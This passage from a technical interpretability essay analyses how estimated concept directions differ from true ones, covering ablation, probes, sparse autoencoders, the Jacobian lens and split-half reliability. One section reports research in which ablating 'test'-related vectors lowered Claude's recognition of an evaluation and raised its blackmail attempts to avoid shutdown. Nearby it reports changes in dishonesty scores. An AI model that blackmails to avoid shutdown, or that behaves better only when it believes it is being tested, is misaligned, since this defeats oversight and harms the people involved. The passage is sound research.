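The true exponent may be higher, because the candidate directions are estimates. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the effect of misalignment in a two-layer network that removes noise from its inputs. It has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, and its true feature directions are known by construction. Along those directions, the fitted exponent was between 3 and 3.4. When they rotated the directions until their cosine with the true ones was about 0.8, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, losing roughly two thirds of its excess over 2. With further rotation, it approached 2.

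The same decline appeared in Gemma. Rotating 40 pairs of concept directions towards random ones lowered the median exponent steadily from 2.4 to 2.0.

The toy network doesn't justify inferring from Gemma's exponent of 2.3 that the concept directions have a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. Its weights are random apart from two tuned scaling factors, and the two researchers don't rely much on its specific values. A language model with perfectly estimated directions and a true exponent of 2.3 would give the same measurement. In preliminary tests, they also found that some directions with high exponents don't behave like features, so a high exponent doesn't show that a direction is a feature either.

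If the same response model held for ablation, which these experiments did not test, ablating an imperfect direction would lose more of the effect than the c² rule predicts. Ablating v moves a contrast by c² times its length along u, while an exact ablation moves it by the whole length. The term for u inside F would therefore be c^(2p) times as large as for an exact ablation. At a cosine of 0.9 and an exponent of 2.3, this factor is 62 percent, compared with 81 percent under the c² rule. F could then change the result further.

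Error correction could also act on the feature that an ablation weakens. A network that pushes strong coordinates back up to their usual value and weak ones down to zero has an S-shaped response, as in the threshold example. It would restore the feature after a small deletion but remove what was left of it after a large one. Whether language models do this to partly deleted features is an open question. An experiment could answer it by deleting known fractions of a direction and plotting the behaviour against the fraction deleted.

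### Sparse autoencoders tested against known features

Artificial networks allow a more direct comparison, because a researcher can compute the cosine between an estimated and a true direction and then intervene. Bal did this in a small, unreviewed, single-author study, using sparse autoencoders trained on a network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 of the features and dropped the other 10.

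Bal checked matches against his cosine threshold of 0.90. He also called a match "causally inert" if the entry was never active in any of 500 samples that contained the feature. Setting such an entry's coefficient to zero changes nothing.

Bal's abstract says that up to 77 percent of the features that passed the 0.90 cosine threshold are inert, but his own counts contradict this. The figure comes from a deliberately poor autoencoder in which 17 of the 22 best matches never became active, so it is a share of all best matches, including those that failed the threshold. That autoencoder recovered only about 11 percent of the features, which is two or three of the 22, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 inert matches as passing, with a cosine of 0.92.

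When he retrained both autoencoders with fixed settings, 18 of 22 features passed the threshold in the poor one, and 3 of those 18 (17 percent) were inert. In the better one, all 22 passed and 2 (9 percent) were inert. The jump from two or three recovered features to 18 suggests that any single training run of the poor autoencoder is weak evidence.

Ablating the inert matches had no effect by definition, because their coefficients were zero. Partial overlap doesn't explain the result, since projecting out a direction with a cosine of 0.92 would remove 85 percent of the feature's contrast, and several inert entries had cosines above 0.99. In the main rerun, all the inert matches came from pairs of opposite features that shared an entry. Bal attributes most of those in the first run to competition, because these autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input,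 and other entries had larger ones. Those other entries presumably carried the feature, so redundancy may be part of the explanation, but he did not ablate them together.

Among the entries that became active, a higher cosine was associated with a more specific effect. Bal divided the drop in the target feature's output by the average movement of all the other outputs. The correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of this ratio was 0.86 in the better autoencoder and 0.47 in the poor one. But the ratio can rise either because the target's output drops more or because the other outputs move less, so we can't tell from these correlations whether the drop was proportional to c².

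Larger synthetic benchmarks have known feature directions but mostly lack a behaviour to measure. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It scores an autoencoder by the average cosine between its entries and their matched features, and by whether each entry becomes active at the right times. The activations come from a formula and feed into no further network, so ablating a direction cannot change any behaviour.

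A researcher cannot use an autoencoder's reconstruction error in place of the cosine. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested three types of autoencoder on 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders accounted for 67 to 73 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) came closer to comparing recovery with intervention. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data and checked whether two ablation-based scores agreed with how well each autoencoder had recovered the true features. One score, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a probe that relies on an irrelevant feature because that feature always accompanied the relevant one in the probe's training data. The test ablates the autoencoder entries most closely associated with the irrelevant feature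 and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

When the test ablated many entries at once, autoencoders that had recovered the true features less well tended to score higher on this metric. On the real model Gemma-2-2b, both this metric and Targeted Probe Perturbation declined as training progressed when the tests ablated 500 entries. Chanin concludes that neither should be used to judge autoencoders. His comparison shows that a larger ablation effect need not indicate better directions, though it ranks whole dictionaries by their effect on probes and does not measure how behaviour varies with cosine for a single direction.

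Before these benchmarks existed, researchers compared autoencoders with supervised features, which are directions estimated from labelled examples. One comparison used indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with the right name. In the first tests, the autoencoders' features were interpretable but controlled the model less well than the supervised features. A follow-up post, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (2024), reported that better-tuned autoencoders trained on the task's own data nearly matched the supervised features, so the initial gap was partly due to tuning. The supervised features were the standard throughout, although they were also estimates.

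## Which direction counts as the true one?

A feature's "true direction" can mean three different vectors. The written direction is the direction the activation moves when the feature changes. The best readout direction is the one whose dot product with the activation predicts the feature most accurately. The used direction is the one later layers respond to. These can be 40 degrees or more apart even with unlimited data, so a cosine of 0.74 between an estimate and a reference doesn't show that either is wrong. The c² rule applies only when u is the written direction, because its derivation starts from a contrast that lies along u.

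### Written and readout directions

Suppose that a feature has the value z and that the activation is

x = zd + ε,

where ε is everything else that varies between inputs. Statisticians call ε noise, although in a language model much of it is probably other features. Raising z by 1 moves the activation by d, so d is the written direction. The difference in means estimates d, provided that ε has the same average in both groups.

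A linear probe with weights m computes m·x = z(m·d) + m·ε. If Σ is the covariance matrix of ε, the noise in this score has variance mᵀΣm. The best probe makes the signal as large as possible relative to the noise, so it maximises

(m·d)² / mᵀΣm.

The numerator is the squared dot product of Σ^(1/2)m and Σ^(−1/2)d, and the denominator is the squared length of Σ^(1/2)m. The ratio is therefore largest when those two vectors are parallel, which gives, up to scale,

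m = Σ⁻¹d.

Suppose d = (1, 0) and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Then Σ⁻¹d is proportional to (1, −0.9), and its cosine with d is 1/√1.81, or about 0.74 (an angle of 42 degrees). The second coordinate contains no information about the feature, but its noise is nearly the same as that in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first therefore keeps the whole signal and cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.19.

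The next table shows what ablation does in this example if half the inputs have z = 1, half have z = 0, and the noise is Gaussian. It includes the first principal component, which is about (0.75, 0.66).

| Direction ablated | Cosine with d | Accuracy when reading along it | Contrast removed | Accuracy of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written direction, d | 1 | 69% | 100% | 50% |
| Best readout, Σ⁻¹d | 0.74 | 87% | 55% | 60% |
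| First principal component | 0.75 | 61% | 57% | 84% |

A probe along the written direction is much less accurate than the best probe, but only ablating the written direction removes all trace of the feature. A researcher who ablated the direction with the highest probe accuracy would leave 45 percent of the contrast in place.

A refitted probe does far better after ablating the principal component than after ablating the other imperfect direction, even though both ablations remove almost the same share of the contrast. Ablating the principal component also removes most of the noise, so the remaining signal is easy to detect. The c² rule gives the size of the remaining contrast, but not its size relative to the noise.

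The written direction, d, and the best readout direction, Σ⁻¹d, are the same if the noise varies equally in every direction or if d is one of the noise's principal axes. Otherwise, if the noise variance along the noisiest axis is κ times that along the quietest, the cosine between the two directions can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ). This minimum is 0.44 in the example, where κ is 19, and 0.20 when κ is 100.

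### Filters and patterns

Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this difference in brain imaging in 2014. They called the readout weights a filter and the written direction a pattern. A filter can put a large weight on a sensor that records nothing of the brain process under study, because that sensor helps cancel noise. A large weight therefore doesn't necessarily show where the process occurs.

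Their remedy is to multiply the filter by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.9) is (0.19, 0), which points along d. Using the covariance of the full activations, which includes the feature's own variation, changes only the length of the result. Each entry of this product is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, so a researcher can compute it without inverting a matrix.

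The conversion returns d exactly only if the probe is optimal. Most researchers penalise large weights during training. In the simplest case, this replaces Σ⁻¹d with (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. In the example, λ = 1 raises the probe's cosine with d from 0.74 to 0.91, and λ = 10 raises it to 0.997. The choice of λ, which researchers often leave at its default, can therefore determine whether a probe lies closer to the filter or the pattern.

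The same choice arises with concept activation vectors, which researchers use mostly to explain image classifiers. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes the usual method, which trains a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random examples. The classifier's weights serve as the concept's direction. The method then takes the dot product of this direction with the gradient of a class score, such as "zebra", with respect to the network's activations. A positive product is supposed to mean that the concept pushes the prediction towards that class.

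That interpretation requires the pattern, because the pattern is the direction the activation moves as the concept gets stronger. Suppose the class score in the two-dimensional example depends only on the second coordinate, so its gradient is (0, 1). Strengthening the concept moves the activation along (1, 0), which doesn't change the score. But the gradient's dot product with the filter is −0.9 for every input, which a user of the method would read as a consistently negative influence.

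Pahde and colleagues proposed pattern-based concept activation vectors to deal with this kind of noise. Wenkmann and Garreau say these vectors follow the direction that best correlates with the concept's intensity, whereas the standard method uses the direction that best separates examples with the concept from those without it. With yes-or-no labels, regressing each coordinate on the label gives exactly the difference in means.

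Filters also change with the dataset. If the noise in the example had a correlation of −0.9 instead of 0.9, the best filter would be (1, 0.9). Its cosine with the original filter is 0.10, although both are perfect for their own data and the written direction is the same. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an earlier finding that vectors for one concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets. Differences between filters might explain part of this finding, and sampling error and changes in d itself could also contribute.

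### The direction that later layers use

A network needn't read a feature along either d or Σ⁻¹d. Suppose that some later layer responds to g·x, where g is a unit vector, and that a researcher ablates v. The contrast that reaches this layer is proportional to u·g before the ablation and to u·g − (v·u)(v·g) after it. The share removed is

(v·u)(v·g) / (u·g).

Suppose a feature is written along u, a later layer reads along g, and we ablate v, whose cosine with u is c. If g equals u, the ablation removes a share c² of the feature's contrast that the layer reads. If v equals either u or g, it removes all of it. Ablating u removes the contrast for every later layer, but ablating g removes it only for layers that read along g, and also removes anything else those layers read along g.

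When all three vectors differ, the fraction removed can be above or below c². If v·u = 0.9, c² is 81 percent. With v·g = 0.3 and u·g = 0.5, the ablation removes 54 percent of the contrast that reaches the layer. With v·g = 0.9 and u·g = 0.74, it removes 109 percent, so the layer receives a weak signal of the opposite sign. A researcher who knows only the cosine with the written direction therefore can't predict the effect on a particular layer, even a linear one.

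In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) gives an example in which the reader, a linear probe, stays fixed while the written direction moves. He trained probes to distinguish unsafe from safe prompts in four base models, then applied them unchanged to successors of those models. One successor of each was a distilled model, made by further training the base model on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

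Distillation rotated the difference in means by 30 to 35 degrees. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equal round clouds and only this rotation mattered, each probe would keep 82 to 86 percent of the class separation, a share equal to the cosine of the angle. But the probes kept 88 to 98 percent. The AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by at most 0.011.

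Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it does not affect the score. He treats this as exploratory, since it is based on four model families and the instruction-tuned successors showed no consistent pattern. The study also did not measure how the models behaved, so the probes serve as a proxy for later layers.

### Cosine depends on the coordinates

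Cosines stay the same if all the axes rotate together, but not if some of them stretch. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but measuring the first coordinate in units ten times smaller turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98.

Researchers rescale the axes when they standardise activations, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe. To use the probe on raw activations, they must divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. They must instead multiply a difference in means computed on standardised data by the standard deviations, because it is a change in the activation rather than a set of weights.

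Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the vector found on standardised data is (1, 1). In raw coordinates, it becomes (1, 0.1) if it is a readout and (1, 10) if it is a written direction, and these two vectors are 79 degrees apart. Leaving it as (1, 1) would be wrong in both cases, with a cosine of 0.77 to either converted vector.

Tsatsos reports his cosines under several conventions. For the main results, he divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. When he instead divided each model's activations by its own standard deviations, the cosines changed by at most 0.013 at the layers he used. Raw cosines between the base and distilled safety directions were much less stable, as the following averages show.

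| Base model | Scaled by base model | Each model scaled by its own | Raw, with range over eight data splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.820 | 0.825 | 0.875 (0.63 to 0.99) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.911 (0.84 to 0.99) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.912 (0.75 to 1.00) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.976 (0.92 to 1.00) |

The results were similar for the two standardised versions but different for the raw one. Tsatsos does not interpret the raw cosines, because a few coordinates with very large values dominate them. In the Math-7B model, one of the eight splits also used the last layer, whose activations had already been normalised, and this may account for some of the range.

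For ablation, however, the c² rule should use the raw cosine, since researchers normally ablate raw activations. Cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 correspond to removing 40 to 98 percent of the contrast. If a few large coordinates make up most of that contrast, the ablation may remove most of its length without removing what later layers use.

The cosine also depends on the kind of vector compared. The raw cosines between the weights of the base probe and those of a new probe trained on the distilled model were only 0.67 to 0.77. Tsatsos calls these lower bounds on agreement, because two penalised probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree.

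Cosine similarity between whole activations can also miss information that a linear probe can read. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models 30 personas and tried to identify the persona from the activations. Linear probes reached average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.97, while classifying each activation by its nearest neighbours in cosine similarity reached only 0.56 to 0.77.

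Restricting the cosines to ten directions taken from the probes raised the nearest-neighbour scores by 0.10 to 0.14, while restricting them to the first ten principal components lowered the scores slightly. The ordinary cosine evidently gave too much weight to variation largely unrelated to persona. For single-sentence sentiment, using the probe directions gave no consistent gain, so the problem doesn't affect every feature or dataset equally.

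Ablation depends on coordinates for the same reason as the cosine, because its formula contains a dot product. Another way to delete a feature is to measure it along the readout m and subtract it along the written direction d:

x' = x − [(m·x)/(m·d)]d.

With d = (1, 0) and m = (1, −0.9), this changes (x₁, x₂) to (0.9x₂, x₂). It replaces the first coordinate with the best guess of it from the second coordinate, and the second coordinate contains no information about the feature. Like ordinary ablation of d, this removes the whole contrast, but the noise it removes has a variance of 0.19, compared with 1 for ordinary ablation. Apart from a constant shift, LEACE, the erasure method from the earlier sections, has this form when it removes a single yes-or-no feature.

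### The causal inner product

A model's own output layer might supply a less arbitrary set of coordinates. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, γ, and the dot product of γ with the final activation gives that token's score. In 2023, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a replacement for the ordinary dot product, called the causal inner product, that makes two concepts perpendicular whenever the concepts can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can.

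Under some further assumptions, they arrived at

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where the covariance is taken over the vocabulary. This is the same as stretching the space until the output vectors vary equally in all directions and then using the ordinary dot product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output vectors have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6 but a causal cosine of 0.35.

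The proposal also connects reading a concept with writing it. It gives each concept one vector for measuring it, such as the difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king", and another for changing it without changing independent concepts. Multiplying the first vector by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the second, so a single inner product covers both. Σ⁻¹d also relates a written direction to a readout through an inverse covariance, but Σ is the covariance of activations, while Cov(γ) is the covariance of output vectors.

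The causal cosine is not clearly the correct one for ablation. The covariance weights every vocabulary entry equally, including fragments the model rarely produces. Nearly perpendicular concepts are also weak evidence for the proposal, since most pairs of vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Ordinary ablation uses the ordinary dot product, so the c² rule would give the wrong share with a causal cosine unless the researcher also used the causal inner product to delete the direction.

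Another difficulty is that researchers usually ablate directions in the middle of a network. Activations there pass through many more layers before they reach the output vectors, and those layers can change how the model represents a concept.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, carries the output vectors back to earlier layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, the lens estimates the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the model's tendency to produce that token, so it estimates a used direction.

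A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry here is the change in one coordinate of the final activation per small change in one coordinate of an earlier activation. The slopes depend on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. The average also covers every starting position, paired with itself and with each later position that the change could affect. Multiplying a token's output vector by this average Jacobian gives the J-lens vector for that token at the earlier activation's layer.

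Averaging over texts separates a general tendency to say a word from its use in a particular text, but it can also produce a vector that the model never uses. If later layers responded along (1, 1) in half of all texts and along (1, −1) in the other half, the average would be (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. It has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept such as "blackmail", which the model splits into several tokens, has no vector of its own. It represents the activation as an unordered collection of concepts and doesn't show how they relate. Its output makes little sense in roughly the first third of the network, and some remains uninterpretable in later layers.

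Another sign of error is that, in part of the network, the next layer amplified the sparse-autoencoder directions most closely associated with a few J-lens vectors more than it amplified the J-lens vectors themselves. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that those autoencoder directions may be closer to the ones the model uses.

The J-lens was compared with two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the output vectors directly to earlier activations, as if all layers used the same coordinates. The tuned lens trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. The average cosine between J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token was close to zero in the first third of the network. It rose to about 0.7 between roughly 38 and 58 percent of the way through and approached 1 in the last few layers.

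Cosine was a poor guide to these methods' outputs. The logit and tuned lenses had a cosine of about 0.9 in the early layers but gave very different predictions, because the tuned lens also adds a constant and the cosine compares only the linear parts.

Gurnee and colleagues also varied how they computed the J-lens. For example, they tried medians in place of means and held the attention patterns fixed while computing the slopes. They compared how well each version detected unspoken intermediate concepts and what effect ablating its vectors had. The results were fairly consistent across versions, but that doesn't establish that the vectors themselves are close.

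### Ablating the J-space

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the whole activation space, and deleting their span would then delete the entire activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive coefficients. In the layers of interest, the J-space component accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explain.

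To ablate it, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position and removed the activation's component along each. They excluded the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. They repeated this over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. The deleted directions varied by position, unlike in the ablations described earlier.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the widest ablation reduced accuracy from near perfect to near zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and trivia recall also fell sharply, to below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The ablation had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in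 a given text. It harmed performance on mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its steps.

These differences are evidence against general damage as the explanation, because it should have harmed the easier tasks too. They don't show that the vectors are exact, because deleting several inexact directions for related words can still remove much of a concept.

In another experiment, researchers ablated a fixed set of vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" in Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a test scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. With the ablation, the share of responses in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still declined in the great majority of cases, so recognising the test was at most one of several reasons for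 its behaviour.

The team also trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task, which lowered its score on a dishonesty test from 0.25 to 0.07 even though nobody interrupted it during the test. Ablating the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so deleting these vectors probably doesn't cause dishonesty in general. A second test was less clear, because ablating 63 such vectors raised the deception scores of both the trained model, from 0.05 to 0.23, and the original model, from 0.38 to 0.48.

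The clearest evidence that written and used directions differ comes from concept vectors computed without the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained 6 to 7 percent of the vector's squared length, so its cosine with the whole vector was about 0.25.

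Researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, then swapped the vector representing its choice with one representing another item. Swapping along the J-space parts of the vectors put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping along the remainders. But the researchers scaled both changes to the same size, while in the original vector the remainder is almost four times as long as the J-space part. The comparison therefore shows which part has more effect per unit of length, not how much each contributes at its natural size.

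The direction the model uses also depends on the behaviour. After the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for Spanish and French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted it. The parts of the network that handle those tasks must have identified the language in some other way. A single u for "the text is Spanish" could therefore be right for one behaviour and wrong for another.

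### How far the J-lens is from the best linear readout

The J-lens measures slopes, while Σ⁻¹d comes from correlations, but in one special case the two agree. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider a smooth function f from an activation h to the model's average future final activation. If h has a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ_h, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

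average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h)Σ_h⁻¹.

The right-hand side is also the matrix of slopes from a least-squares regression of f(h) on h, so in the Gaussian case the J-lens gives the best linear prediction of the future final activation. For one token, let y be the score that its output vector gives to f(h). The token's J-lens vector is then Σ_h⁻¹Cov(h, y), which has the same form as Σ⁻¹d. Multiplying this vector by Σ_h gives the corresponding pattern, Cov(h, y), which describes how activations vary with the token's score. The pattern can point in quite a different direction from the J-lens vector, so even a perfect J-lens vector need not be the u in the c² rule.

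Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, so the gap can be large. Let f(h) = tanh(5h), an S-shaped curve that is steep near zero and flat further out, and let h be −1 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half. The average slope at those points is about 0.001, but the least-squares slope is about 1, because the output changes from about −1 to about 1 as h does. The average Jacobian would therefore give almost no weight to a feature that determines the output. Activation plateaus like those in GPT-2 could produce a milder version of this error, which would turn the J-lens vector away from some features and towards others.

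Yan and colleagues show that the gap exactly equals the covariance between the output and a term that measures how far the distribution of h departs from a Gaussian. Even the best linear prediction has a separate error, because no linear map can reproduce a curve. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank towards the output layers, which fits the lens's poor performance early in the network. Their reported total is harder to interpret because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared difference between matrices of slopes, and the two have different units.

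They also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the size of the Jacobians. The lens was better at finding the right intermediate concepts when it used only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest values. The original average over all positions is therefore only one reasonable definition of the J-lens vector, and by this measure it is not the best.

Gurnee and colleagues tested a variant they call the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue. They subtracted the average for all the words, then multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix with a small penalty added, which gives an estimate of Σ⁻¹d. For single-token concepts, the template lens performed about as well as the J-lens, slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others.

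However, the template lens sometimes found the final answer in early layers where the J-lens found the intermediate concept. This plausibly happens because its directions are chosen by prediction alone. Information that predicts a word can be present in an activation well before later layers use it to produce that word, and the most predictive direction includes this information whether or not later layers use it.

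## How close do estimated directions come to their target?

A difference in means computed from a few dozen examples can have a cosine of only 0.6 with the direction it would reach given unlimited data. More examples raise that cosine, and researchers can estimate it by comparing directions computed from separate halves of their data. But if the two groups of examples differ in something besides the feature, both halves contain the same bias, and the directions computed from them can be nearly identical even though both are wrong.

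### Sampling error in a difference in means

Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' average activations with unlimited data. Suppose for now that the groups differ only in the feature, so Δ lies along u. A researcher who averages n₁ examples with the feature and n₂ without it gets Δ + ξ, where ξ is sampling error. If the activations within each group have covariance matrix Σ, the squared length of ξ is on average

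tr Σ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Averaging n examples divides each of those variances by n.

In a space of many dimensions, ξ is usually almost perpendicular to Δ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimate is then about ‖Δ‖² + ‖ξ‖², and its squared cosine with Δ is

c² ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (‖Δ‖² + tr Σ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

By the c² rule, this is also the share of the feature's contrast that ablating the estimate removes.

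As an invented example, suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and the noise has variance 1 in each, so tr Σ is 4,096. The last column of the table shows how well the estimated direction classifies new examples if the noise is Gaussian and the threshold is halfway between the true means.

| Length of Δ | Examples per class | Cosine with u | Contrast removed | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
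| 10 | 50 | 0.62 | 38% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.93 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.15 | 2% | 56% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.44 | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.84 | 71% | 80% |

In the first row, the estimate classifies almost perfectly, yet ablating it leaves 62 percent of the contrast. Classifying well only requires the signal to exceed the noise along the single direction v, but the cosine depends on the noise in all 4,096 directions added together. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a direction is close to its target.

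Estimating the direction of a weak feature takes far more data. In this example, reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 350 examples per class when Δ has length 10, and about 8,700 when it has length 2.

The size of the smaller group limits the cosine. With 50 examples that have the feature and an unlimited number that don't, the cosine in the first row rises only from 0.62 to 0.74, because the error in the smaller group's average remains.

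Sampling error also tends to be largest along directions where activations vary most, because the averages are noisiest there. The off-target direction w therefore tends to have high variance, which makes overshoots like the one in the earlier b = 10 example more likely.

The formula assumes that examples are independent. Four messages on the same topic may share some peculiarity, and they then contribute less information than four unrelated ones. Matched pairs, in which every positive message has a negative partner on the same topic, contribute more information. Whatever the partners share cancels in the subtraction, so only the variance of the differences matters.

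### The 1/N result for concept activation vectors

Wenkmann and Garreau studied part of this formula for the concept directions used to explain classifiers. They treated the concept examples as fixed and the N reference examples as random draws. For a difference in means, the variance of the vector, summed over its coordinates, is exactly tr Σ/N, where Σ is the covariance of the reference activations. They proved that, for large N, the variance also falls as 1/N when the vector comes from a trained linear classifier, either logistic regression or a support vector machine.

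They tested the result on images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The models included ResNet-50 (an image classifier), a BERT-based sentiment classifier, the small language model SmolLM2, and CLIP, which matches images to captions. For values of N from 10 to 300, they computed 50 concept vectors from different random reference sets, measured the variance among them, and repeated the procedure ten times.

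Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls approximately as 1/N for every method and type of data, but their fitted curves, of the form a/N + b, are less uniform. If b were zero, the variance would fall by a factor of 30 between N = 10 and N = 300. In one ResNet-50 layer, the fitted curve falls by a factor of 21 for the difference in means, 7 for logistic regression, and only 1.6 for support vector machines. For the difference in means in the BERT-based model, b is almost zero. The 1/N result therefore describes the difference in means well over this range, but a researcher who trains a classifier may gain much less from extra reference examples.

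In further tests, larger sets of concept examples also made the vectors more stable. In the model for tabular data, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the variance too, while the random starting point of training had little effect.

This variance measures how far the vectors scatter around their own average, and that average can be wrong. Repetitions that use the same concept examples all share the error from those examples. In the worked example, with 50 concept examples, the variance would approach zero as N grew, but the cosine with u would stay below 0.74.

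### Split-half agreement

The sampling formula requires ‖Δ‖ and tr Σ. Split-half agreement can be computed without knowing either. A researcher randomly divides the data into two halves, estimates a direction from each, and takes the cosine r between the two directions.

Let t be the unit vector that the method would return with unlimited data. Each half then gives

v₁ = ht + √(1 − h²) w₁ and v₂ = ht + √(1 − h²) w₂,

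where h is the cosine of a half-sample estimate with t, and w₁ and w₂ are unit vectors perpendicular to t. If the two halves have independent errors, w₁ and w₂ are nearly perpendicular to each other, so

r = v₁·v₂ ≈ h².

Split-half agreement therefore estimates a squared cosine, and a half-sample estimate's cosine with t is about √r, which is higher than r.

An estimate from the full sample is better still, because doubling the data halves the squared length of the error. If that squared length is k‖Δ‖² for a half sample, then r = 1/(1 + k), and the squared cosine for the full sample is 1/(1 + k/2). Substituting k = (1 − r)/r gives

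c² ≈ 2r/(1 + r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 to correct the reliability of psychological measurements. In the first row of the earlier table, two halves of 25 examples per class would have an agreement of 0.23. The formula converts this to 0.38, which matches the table.

| Agreement r | Half-sample cosine with t | Removed by half-sample estimate | Full-sample cosine with t | Removed by full-sample estimate |
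|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.93 | 87% | 0.96 | 93% |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 10% | 0.43 | 18% |

The shares removed in the table refer to a contrast along t. The two half-sample estimates of the derailing direction have r = 0.82, so if their errors are independent, each has a cosine of about 0.91 with its limit.

Neuroscientists use the same correction to estimate the best score any model of a brain recording could achieve. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) give √(2r/(1 + r)) as an estimate of the correlation between an average of repeated recordings and the noise-free signal. The usual derivation assumes that every recording contains the same signal plus independent noise of equal variance. Maier and colleagues found that common estimators can give values that are too low when this assumption fails, for example because one method treats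 real differences between repetitions as noise.

If a feature's direction varies by topic, r is lower when the two halves of the data contain different topics. The lower value is appropriate if the researcher wants a direction that applies to topics in general, but too pessimistic if only the sampled topics matter.

Splitting also avoids having to estimate how noise varies across coordinates. Bao, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Spike Estimation from Heteroscedastic Noise via Random Splitting*, use this advantage in a related problem, measuring the strength of a simple pattern hidden in a noisy matrix. They randomly assign each entry of the matrix to one of two parts. They can then recover the pattern's strength without knowing the noise variances, provided the pattern is strong enough.

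### Sentiment directions in three languages

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured split-half agreement for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, they had 100 pairs of messages, four pairs on each of 25 topics, with one message in each pair sounding pleased and the other annoyed. They ran the messages through three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and through AfroLlama, a model aimed at African languages, and computed differences in means at every layer.

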